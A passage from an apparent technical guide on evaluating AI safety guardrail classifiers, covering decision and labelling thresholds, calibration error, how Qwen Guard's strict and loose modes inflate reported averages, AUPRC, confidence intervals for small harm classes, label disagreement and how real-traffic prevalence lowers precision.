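Some guardrails let customers set a threshold for each class. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report from an Alibaba group, describes one that picks the most likely category and marks the item as unsafe if that category's probability reaches its threshold. This rule can miss harmful messages when categories overlap. Suppose the model gives a message a probability of 45% for dangerous weapons, 40% for terrorism and 15% for safe. With all thresholds at 50%, the guardrail lets the message through, even though the two harmful categories have a combined probability of 85%.

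Other products have private thresholds. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score and a flag for every class, but *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not disclose the score needed to trigger the flag. From OpenAI's sample result for the war film, a developer can infer only that the threshold is no higher than 0.86 for violence and above 0.38 for graphic violence.

### When a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

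A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

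If a model is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and 75 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 20 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) for nine guardrails on 12 public datasets. The lowest average was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Liu and colleagues regard anything over 10% as poor. Most of the errors came from overconfidence; Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%.

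Calibration also varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the prompts in HarmBench. A developer who tuned a threshold on text like OpenAI's could not rely on it for requests like those in HarmBench. Good classification doesn't guarantee good calibration. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

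These models are from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen Guard is among the strongest classifiers and has a high AUPRC, yet makes many errors with more than 90% confidence. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, has the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%.

A simple remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, this doesn't change the ranking of items or any decision at a threshold of 0.5. It makes the probabilities roughly match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of items scored 0.8 for "unsafe" are in fact unsafe. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it reduced one guardrail's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%.

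That paper also tested a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. After the reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, so an operator who wanted fewer false alarms had almost no intermediate thresholds to choose from. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the guardrail kept about a tenth of its recall. A buyer could not tell this from its score at the default setting.

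Liu and colleagues measured calibration only for safe-or-unsafe verdicts, because the guardrails and datasets did not share a list of classes. A developer who wants to use the cost formula for self-harm instructions needs to know how well the scores for that class are calibrated, and a good overall ECE doesn't show that.

### Where the threshold came from

Developers can fix a threshold before testing, tune it on separate data, or choose it using the test set. The same classifier may get a different score under each practice, and only the first two give a score that a customer could have obtained without knowing the test labels.

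YuFeng-XGuard reports thresholds fixed in advance, at 0.5 for all prompts and 0.8 for all responses. This makes results easy to reproduce, but a standard value can be unfair to some models. *FanarGuard* (2025), which compared Arabic and English guardrails, searched for the best thresholds for two versions of ShieldGemma and found 0.14 and 0.17, so testing ShieldGemma at 0.5 probably understates what it can do. FanarGuard at least kept each model's threshold the same across all benchmarks instead of tuning it for each one.

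*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a chatbot's internal state while the chatbot writes. Before running it on the test benchmarks, the developers used a separate set of conversations to choose the threshold that caught the most harmful answers within their first 16 tokens (words or parts of words) while triggering on at most 10% of safe answers. The threshold was 1.39 for one chatbot and 2.66 for another. Using one chatbot's threshold on the other would have exceeded the 10% limit or caught fewer harmful answers than the limit allowed.

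A tuned threshold may not carry over to new data, as tests in *UniGuard* (2026) illustrate. The paper's guardrail decides a case itself when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The team tuned the confidence threshold on development data so that the guardrail would decide at least 80% of cases. With an uncalibrated model, the scores were not stable when the guardrail was applied to other kinds of input, such as the actions of AI agents. The paper's "selective F1" counts only the cases the guardrail decided, so readers also need to know what share of cases that was.

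Tuning a threshold for the wrong target can also produce a useless setting. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts and responses that people rated on a five-step scale from benign to extreme. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four steps. The strict policy treats only benign items as safe, the moderate policy also treats low-severity items as safe, and the loose policy treats only the top two steps as unsafe. For each policy, the team chose thresholds for existing guardrails that maximized F1 on a separate validation set.

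Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.67% on prompts under the strict policy, exactly what a classifier gets by flagging everything when half of the items are unsafe. WildGuard's F1 scores on responses, 66.67% under the strict policy and 54.55% under the moderate one, also match the values for flagging everything to two decimals. The tuned thresholds almost certainly made the guardrails block every item. No operator would use such a setting, but it can have a higher F1 than a more selective one that misses many unsafe items.

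Tuning made less difference for the team's own model, FlexGuard, which rates severity from 0 to 100. Its F1 on prompts, averaged over the three policies, was 80.3% with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 taken from the written rating scale, and 81.8% with thresholds tuned on the validation set.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tries many thresholds on 970 prompts and reports a best F1 of 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. Because the same prompts were used to choose the threshold and compute the score, 0.971 is the best result found on those prompts, not a prediction of performance on new ones. With one threshold and hundreds of prompts, chance usually inflates the score only slightly. The inflation grows when developers choose a new threshold for each class or dataset, especially if there are few examples.

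*ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on its guardrail, gives an "optimal F1" for models that produce scores, which normally means the best F1 at any threshold on the test data. WildGuard produces only a verdict, so it has an ordinary F1. The 4.3-point lead over WildGuard in the abstract is the difference between ShieldGemma's optimal F1 and WildGuard's ordinary F1 on two public datasets. This lead may fairly represent what a customer gains from an adjustable threshold, but only if the customer finds the best threshold.

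The same table lists OpenAI's moderation service with an F1 of 25.4% and an AUPRC of 0.588 on ToxicChat. That F1 cannot be the optimal one, because if no threshold gave an F1 above 25.4%, the AUPRC could not exceed about 0.32. The Google team took its rivals' results on public datasets from earlier papers, so 25.4% is probably the F1 at an ordinary threshold. OpenAI's service therefore looks worse than it would have under the table's stated method.

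Optimal F1 scores can also appear in other papers without the word "optimal". The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma has optimal F1 scores of 82.1% and 69.4% on the two public datasets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists the same scores as plain F1, and does the same for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### The two modes of Qwen Guard

Qwen Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. To create the controversial label, the Qwen team trained models on data with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marked the items on which the models disagreed. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so the two modes work like a low and a high threshold for calling an item unsafe.

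The table gives F1 on the English prompt benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter version and its closest rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. That model is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Qwen Guard, strict | Qwen Guard, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
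| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen Guard, using the better mode on each benchmark (loose for the first two, strict for the other five). Using a single mode throughout gives an average of 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the mode, by this reference's own calculation from the published scores. Qwen Guard is slightly behind PolyGuard in either mode alone, but three points ahead when the better mode is chosen for each benchmark.

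The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a reported average of 88.1, higher than any rival in the table. But its single-mode means are 84.7 and 84.6, below both PolyGuard and WildGuard (85.8). Those means are still impressive for a model less than a tenth of their size.

The team disclosed in the table's caption that the average uses the optimal mode for each benchmark, and the table underlines the chosen scores and prints the others. But the caption of the chart on the report's first page describes these averages only as average F1 scores.

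Qwen Guard's lead on English responses and Chinese prompts doesn't depend on choosing the mode after testing. On English responses, its reported average is 83.9 and its strict-mode average is 83.6, while the next-best model averages 79.9. On Chinese prompts, using strict mode alone would lower its reported score from 85.1 to 81.5, but the next-best model scores only 68.4.

The team's defence is that the benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis labels borderline prompts as unsafe and OpenAI's dataset labels many of them as safe, so a model with one fixed setting will lose points on at least one benchmark even if it understands the text perfectly. This is a serious argument, because a real customer has one policy, and if the customer picks the setting that fits it, the better score is the relevant one.

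A deployer with a few hundred labeled prompts from its own service could try both modes to see which works better. The gaps between them on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis are 12 to 16 points, so even a modest sample would probably be enough. A deployer without labels would have to guess from the benchmarks, and could guess badly wrong. For example, a company with a public chatbot might choose loose mode based on ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot prompts. But if its users write in Arabic, a more relevant benchmark may be the multilingual RTP-LX, where F1 is 88.4% in strict mode and 43.5% in loose mode.

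The Qwen team compared an earlier build of the 4-billion-parameter model with one trained without the controversial label, which also helps show where the benefit lies. The means below are again calculated from the published scores.

| Version | Mean F1 on the seven prompt benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Without the label | 85.8 |
| With the label, strict | 85.6 |
| With the label, loose | 85.1 |
| With the label, better mode on each | 89.4 |

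The label did not improve the model's average performance in either mode. The whole gain comes from being able to choose between the modes, which competing models with only two verdicts do not offer. This choice is useful only to customers who can tell which mode to choose.

Two later reports list the modes as separate entries. The last two columns show how the better-mode method would have changed the outcome.

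| Report | Benchmarks | Strict | Loose | Better mode on each | Best existing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | 7 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | PolyGuard, 87.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 10 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | PolyGuard, 79.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | 5 | 79.7 | 84.0 | 85.7 | BingoGuard, 84.4 |

In all three sets of benchmarks, Qwen Guard scores below the best existing rival (not counting the new models introduced in the last two reports) if it must stay in one mode, and above that rival if it can switch modes. Separate rows for the two modes show readers how much the wrong mode lowers the score and let them compare Qwen Guard fairly with models that have one setting. The rows also show that the better mode depends on the benchmarks selected, since the modes are level in the first two reports and loose mode is more than four points ahead in the third.

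A classifier may perform worse under some policies even when its threshold is tuned for each one. On FlexBench, Ding and colleagues tuned Qwen Guard's threshold for each policy, but its F1 on prompts still fell from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one. They take this as evidence that models trained on yes-or-no labels cannot adapt to a new policy. Part of the drop occurs because the unsafe share of items falls from half to a quarter, which tends to lower F1 for any model. However, FlexGuard's F1 fell only from 84.0% to 78.3% on the same items, so the smaller unsafe share cannot explain all of Qwen Guard's drop.

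### From tenth place to first

In their comparison of 14 guard models, Harsh and colleagues counted every "controversial" verdict by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard as unsafe. They also report the result of counting these verdicts as safe.

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 61.33% | about 7% | 10th |
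| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 75.63% | about 46% | 1st |

One decision about one label moved the model up nine places, but also raised the share of safe samples it flagged from one in 14 to almost half. These false positive rates can be calculated from the recall, precision and size of the test. The study ranks models by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. Without a limit on false positives, though, this ranking favors the model with the most sensitive setting. Ranked by F1, a model from NVIDIA would be first with 76.1%, just ahead of Qwen Guard.

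Harsh and colleagues argue that a third verdict does not help because a production system must either block an item or let it through. But many services can also send an item to a human reviewer, and the controversial label would suit that well. Still, the team rightly disclosed its decision and measured the effect. Without the table showing that effect, a buyer would have no reason to suspect that the same model can look either the best in the study or mediocre, depending on how the label is treated.

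Strict mode does not always cause so many false alarms. The version of Qwen Guard that raised no false alarms in the test by Waibl and colleagues was also in strict mode, but that test left out borderline content, which is where the two modes differ.

### The threshold behind the labels

Some datasets have a threshold of their own, which decides which items count as harmful in the first place. It has nothing to do with the classifier under test, but it can move the results just as much. The cutoff of 0.5 that Harsh and colleagues applied to the Perspective API scores is one example. These are the results for Qwen Guard on the whole benchmark with that cutoff and two others:

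| Labelling threshold | Samples labeled unsafe | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% | 81.9% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 92.3% | 33.8% | 49.4% |

The classifier gives the same verdicts in every row, flagging about 67% of the samples. Only the reference labels differ, because each row uses a different labelling threshold. The classifier's developer could report a precision of 96.5% or a recall of 92.3% from the same run by leaving out the threshold.

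The two kinds of threshold also have opposite effects on recall and precision. A higher decision threshold makes the classifier flag fewer cases, so recall falls and precision usually rises. A higher labelling threshold removes doubtful cases from the unsafe group. The remaining unsafe cases are easier to catch, so recall rises, but flags on the doubtful cases now count as false positives, so precision falls. If a report's labels come from scores, "We used a threshold of 0.5" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to either threshold.

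Harsh and colleagues justify their cutoff partly by saying that F1 peaks at 0.5, but in their table it peaks at 0.4 for all five models listed. Even a peak at 0.5 would be a weak justification, because the labels should reflect what people consider harmful, and the cutoff that gives classifiers their best scores may not do that. Their stronger argument is that the three models with the highest recall stay in the same order at every cutoff.

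### What AUPRC averages over

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUPRC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The AERIC paper does this for some of its tests and rightly calls the results "threshold-free ranking evaluations". Nobody can inflate an AUPRC by picking a favorable threshold, and it is a sensible way to compare how well models separate harmful items from harmless ones.

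But a customer has to run the classifier at some threshold, and two classifiers with the same AUPRC can behave very differently there. Take a test with 100 harmful items and two invented classifiers, each with only two possible thresholds:

| Classifier | High threshold | Low threshold | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flags 50 items, all harmful | Flags 400 items, including all 100 harmful ones | 0.625 |
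| B | Flags 128 items, 80 of them harmful | Flags 160 items, including all 100 harmful ones | 0.625 |

A's AUPRC is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25%, and B's is 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 62.5%, so both are 62.5%. A forum that removes posts automatically and must avoid wrongful removals would choose A at its high threshold, because three in eight of B's flags are wrong at either threshold. A crisis service that has to find every relevant message would choose B, because its staff would read 160 messages instead of the 400 they would read with A. Each would use only one part of the precision-recall curve. The crisis service would never use A's high threshold, which accounts for 80% of A's AUPRC.

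Published results have similar gaps. *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's report on its guardrail, gives the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma an AUPRC of 0.704 on a combined set of public tests, with recall of 27.7% and precision of 88.3%. Someone who mistook the AUPRC for a detection rate would expect the model to catch more than twice as many harmful items as it did. The IBM team gave ShieldGemma only its policy on dangerous content, so some of the misses come from a policy mismatch. The high precision also suggests the threshold was too strict for this test, which fits the low optimal threshold of 0.14 or 0.17 in the FanarGuard comparison.

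Pooling different kinds of harmful prompt in one AUPRC also hides differences in how the threshold affects them. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports an average precision of 0.997 over all 970 prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of blatant requests, and from the unsafe half of XSTest. The AdvBench prompts scored so high that the filter stopped nearly all of them over a wide range of thresholds. On XSTest, the share of harmful prompts that got an answer rose substantially as the threshold went up. An operator who raised the threshold to reduce complaints about blocked questions would therefore let through more of the less obvious harmful requests, and results on AdvBench would not show it.

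## Classes with few test examples

In an invented example, a classifier caught 760 of 800 harassing messages (95%) and 3 of 10 requests for weapons instructions (30%). The weapons figure is much less precise. One more catch would have raised it to 40%, compared with an increase of about a tenth of a point for harassment. A complete per-class table can therefore mislead if it gives only percentages, because readers can't tell how many examples are behind each one.

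### The interval around three of ten

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a test result by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For recall, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It contains every recall *r* for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*, where the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) for *n* examples. Solving for the two ends gives

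(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed recall and *z* is 1.96. For three of ten, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Class | Caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 760 of 800 | 95% | 93.3–96.3% |
| Sexual content | 135 of 150 | 90% | 84.2–93.8% |
| Self-harm instructions | 24 of 40 | 60% | 44.6–73.7% |
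| Weapons instructions | 3 of 10 | 30% | 10.8–60.3% |

The classifier is clearly worse at weapons than at harassment. It may also be worse at weapons than at self-harm, but the test is inconclusive because a 95% interval for the difference in recall just includes zero.

The 30% catch rate is exact for those ten requests, and the interval describes the uncertainty about the rate for other requests of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, calls the first rate benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. A school choosing a filter needs to know the generalized accuracy, since its pupils will not type the ten test prompts. The Wilson interval assumes that the ten requests resemble a random draw from all such requests.

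Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works well only on large tests. If the classifier had caught none of the ten requests, this formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty despite the small sample. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 28%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 items each. Even with 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test items, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all recalls as equally likely. For three of ten, the Bayesian interval is 10.9% to 61.0%, almost the same as Wilson.

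F1 is not a simple proportion, so its interval needs a different method. Bowyer and colleagues simulate many plausible mixes of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and calculate F1 for each. For the weapons class, which has an F1 of 30%, this gives an interval of about 11% to 57%.

Averaging the classes doesn't remove the uncertainty. The macro recall of 68.75% has a margin of error of about eight points, and roughly three quarters of its variance comes from the ten weapons requests.

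Official guidance is beginning to address small test samples. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 with a section on analyzing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough items for their purpose, but it does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is more specific. It recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results on tests with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. It also cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

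### No misses in *n* examples

A perfect score on a small class is easy to overrate. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is *m*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent examples without a miss is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect score satisfies

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With ten examples the rule gives 30%, compared with the exact 26%, and with 100 examples it is nearly exact.

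A developer therefore needs about 300 examples without a miss to show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of weapons requests. With one miss, the number rises to about 475. A perfect score on one of the 100-prompt classes in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues would still be compatible with a miss rate of 3%. The rule also applies to false positives. Qwen Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in that benchmark, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1%.

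(This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at about 3.8/*n*.)

### The first Llama Guard

The first Llama Guard is now of historical interest, but its paper gives enough detail to show the problem. Inan and colleagues labeled 13,997 prompts with responses and randomly assigned three quarters to training and the rest to testing. They give class counts only for the whole dataset, so the test counts below are estimates.

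| Class | Prompts in the dataset | Expected in the test | Weight of one test prompt in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 979 | 0.1 points |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 438 | 0.2 points |
| Controlled substances | 566 | 142 | 0.7 points |
| Sexual content | 283 | 71 | 1.4 points |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 42 | 2.4 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 22 | 4.5 points |

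Because the split was random, the actual number of self-harm prompts could easily be 15 or 30. There are similarly few responses, about 24 for self-harm and 56 for weapons.

The paper describes Llama Guard's scores as very high in every category. On prompts, its AUPRC was 0.842 for self-harm and 0.798 for weapons. With 22 harmful examples, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom can lower AUPRC by about 0.045, roughly the gap between the two classes. Self-harm responses scored 0.943, and their larger gap from self-harm prompts amounts to two or three examples. The scores therefore can't show whether the model is weaker on self-harm or weapons, or whether it handles self-harm better in responses than in prompts.

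AUPRC is not a proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't strictly apply to it. As a rough guide, the formula gives ranges of 0.64 to 0.94 for self-harm and 0.65 to 0.89 for weapons, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for criminal planning. The self-harm scores could come from either an excellent classifier or a mediocre one. Even a classifier with a perfect result on 22 prompts could miss one in eight on a larger set.

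Some conclusions don't need a large sample. OpenAI's moderation service scored only 0.035 on the same weapons prompts, which is too low to be due to chance even with 42 examples. The table can also support the claim that Llama Guard was good at detecting criminal planning in data like Meta's.

### Support in later reports

Some later reports give their class counts, which often change how a result is interpreted. Iris's 61.1% on chemical weapons comes from 157 requests, so the best rival, at 65.6%, caught only seven more. The 95% interval for Iris runs from 53% to 68%, so Iris is very unlikely to catch 80% of such requests, but it is uncertain whether the rival is better.

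Da Cruz Filho and colleagues list between 76 and 300 prompts per class in their main test. They give 95% intervals for macro F1 and false alarms, and decline to rank models whose intervals overlap, but they give no intervals for per-class scores. On self-harm, with 100 prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.684 and DistilBERT 0.671, a gap that one or two prompts could account for. The smaller Llama Guard 3 scored higher than the larger version on three classes, but two of those leads were under three points. Only the third, a 12-point lead on hate and defamation, a class with 200 prompts, is probably more than chance.

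Without counts, as in OpenAI's 2026 table, outsiders can't make even this rough check.

Counts can also mislead when many items come from the same source. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tests chatbots that look up documents before answering. The version used in the paper has five questions about biological weapons and seven about radiological ones. Five chatbots answered each question under four conditions, which makes 100 responses about biological weapons but only 20 per question. If one question is unusually easy to recognize as harmful, that affects all 20 of its responses. Treating the 100 responses as independent would make the interval far too narrow. In simulations of grouped items by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups kept its intended coverage at every size. The same problem arises when a developer turns a few prompts into hundreds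 by rewording them.

### The best and worst of many classes

Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% on each of 14 classes, and its makers test it on 20 examples of each. By chance alone, the best class will on average show a recall of about 94% and the worst about 64%. A reader who saw this 30-point gap would look for a cause other than chance. With 200 examples per class, the expected range is only about 75% to 85%.

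The highest and lowest observed scores tend to reflect real differences between classes, exaggerated by chance, so both will usually move toward the middle on a new test. A product page that names the three best classes out of 14 therefore tends to overstate their performance, and a critic who quotes only the worst class tends to understate its performance. Publishing the worst recall is still useful, but it needs the number of test examples and a confidence interval beside it, and a second test with new examples would be better.

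The same effect occurs when someone picks the best of several models. The rival score of 65.6% on chemical weapons was the highest among seven models, so luck probably raised it more than it raised Iris's score, which was not picked from a group. This further weakens the evidence for the rival's lead.

Intervals don't fully solve the problem either, because with 14 independent 95% intervals, there is about a 51% chance that at least one misses its true value. For comparisons among many systems, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens every interval so that there is a 95% chance they all contain their true values. Applied to the invented test's four classes, it widens the weapons interval from 11–60% to 8–67%.

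### Borrowing from other classes

Statisticians who run national surveys have long faced a similar problem, with plenty of respondents in total and very few in some districts. Their solution, small area estimation, uses results from other districts to steady the estimate for a small one. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt it to AI tests. In its simplest form, with the same expected value for every class, the estimate is

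*γ* × (class's own result) + (1 − *γ*) × (average of the classes), where *γ* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *d*)

Here *d* is the sampling variance of the class's own result and *σ*² is the variance of the true values across classes. A class with many examples has a small *d*, so its own result gets nearly all the weight.

For weapons instructions, *d* is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10, or 0.021. If true recalls typically differ from the average by 20 points, *σ*² is 0.04 and *γ* is 0.66. The estimate is then 0.66 × 30% + 0.34 × 68.75%, or about 43%, while the estimate for harassment stays at 95%.

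This method keeps a separate figure for each class instead of merging classes with few examples. Kawano and colleagues found that it brought estimates closer to the true values and gave better intervals, both on a benchmark and on a set of real conversations that people had graded. Neither dataset tested safety classifiers.

For a critical class, the move from 30% to 43% calls for caution. The formula treats weapons instructions like any other class. If the developers had little training data on weapons, the raw 30% may be closer to the truth, and the adjustment would hide part of a real weakness. As Kawano and colleagues note, a wrong assumption about how classes relate does the most damage in the smallest classes. A developer can reduce this risk by borrowing only from related classes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025)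 does this by sharing information within a domain but not between domains. In the invented test, borrowing from self-harm instructions alone would give about 40%. Because the adjusted figure depends on such choices, a report that gives one should print "3 of 10" next to it.

### When the labels are in doubt

All these intervals are valid only if the labels are correct. If one of the ten weapons requests is really harmless, even a perfect classifier can't score above 90% against the labels. More test examples would narrow the interval without removing this error.

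Labelers often disagree about which items belong in the test class. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three guardrails classify the same chatbot responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and just under 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the other two. The table shows the share of responses that each guardrail classified as unsafe.

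| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 4.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |

If the first judge labeled a test set of 100 responses, it would find four unsafe responses about biological weapons, while the third would find 21 in the same set. The class's support and every recall calculated from it would therefore depend on the judge. Part of the disagreement comes from policy mismatch, since ShieldGemma has no policy on financial crime. The study compared automated judges, so it doesn't show how much human experts would disagree.

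Wrong labels can raise a classifier's score if it makes the same mistakes as the labeler. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues mapped other benchmarks' labels onto their seven classes and acknowledge that they never checked the mapping against human judgment. They argue that mapping errors would affect all models alike and leave their order unchanged. That holds only if all the models' mistakes resemble the mapping errors to the same degree.

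High overall agreement with people does not rule out this problem. In simulations by Arawjo, comparing systems by an AI judge's raw scores often showed differences that did not exist. For several measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was greatest when the judge's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers regard as almost perfect. Even a small bias can consistently favor one system, and a large test then makes the false difference look certain.

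Developers can correct the judge's errors by having people label a random sample. Suppose a classifier flags 500 messages for weapons instructions and an AI judge considers 70% of them harmful. If people check 50 of the 500 at random and find that the judge's figure is ten percentage points too high on that sample, the corrected precision is 60%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, still needs human labels in the class itself, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scoring on a representative sample, but such a sample of 200 items from the invented test would usually contain no weapons requests, so developers have to sample rare classes separately.

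### Is a small sample a reason to leave a class out?

A developer might argue that a recall based on ten examples is mostly noise, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Readers tend to remember a figure like 30% and forget its confidence interval, and a competitor could quote the figure without the interval. Arawjo's software similarly reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

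This is a good argument against printing "30%" on its own, but a weaker one for leaving the class out, because the school would then have only the other classes to judge by. "3 of 10 caught, 95% interval 11–60%" is short and makes it clear that the class is largely untested. The minimum of 15 is a cautious default for software that also compares systems. Bowyer and colleagues found that Wilson intervals for a single proportion worked well with as few as three items.

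Ten examples can also be enough to reveal a serious weakness. If the classifier's true recall on weapons were 90%, the chance of it catching three or fewer out of ten would be about one in 110,000. The school can therefore rule out the performance it would have expected based on the other classes. Good results on a small class are much weaker evidence. Ten out of ten would give an interval of 72% to 100%, and two out of two would give 34% to 100%. A developer who publishes results for small classes only when they are good would therefore be leaving out the stronger evidence.

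## Test mix, prevalence and denominators

A larger test narrows the interval around a result, but the result still depends on that test's mix of items. The invented classifier's precision on weapons instructions is 30%, since three of its ten weapons flags are right. Weapons requests make up one in 1,000 items in that test, but might make up only one in 100,000 messages from real users. In a million of those messages, the classifier would catch three of the ten weapons requests and wrongly flag about 780 other messages, at a rate of seven in every 9,000. Precision would drop to about 0.4% with the same classifier and threshold.

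### From the test to real traffic

Recall depends only on the harmful items in a test, and the false positive rate only on the harmless ones. Adding more harmless items of the same kind changes neither. Precision combines both groups, so it depends on their proportions:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

F1 includes precision, so it changes too. For weapons instructions, it would drop from 30% to about 0.8%.

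Companies seldom publish how common each harm is in their traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early version of OpenAI's moderation model, is an exception. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 1.49% of items were sexual content, 0.55% harassment and 0.09% self-harm, while 96.57% were safe. The table applies these shares to the invented classifier, using the self-harm share for self-harm instructions and keeping the weapons share at one in 100,000.

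| Class | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision in traffic | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 5,225 | 4,420 | 54% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 13,410 | 1,642 | 89% | 90% |
| Self-harm instructions | 540 | 1,776 | 23% | 60% |
| Weapons instructions | 3 | 778 | 0.4% | 30% |

Precision on sexual content hardly changes, because that class is about as common in OpenAI's traffic as in the invented test. Precision drops for the other three classes because they are rarer in the traffic than in the test.

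The traffic shares are uncertain for rare classes. Elsewhere in the paper, Markov and colleagues put self-harm at 0.04% of user prompts, which would lower the 23% to about 12%. The random sample behind the 0.09% seems to have contained about 6,000 items, so only five or six of them would have been self-harm.

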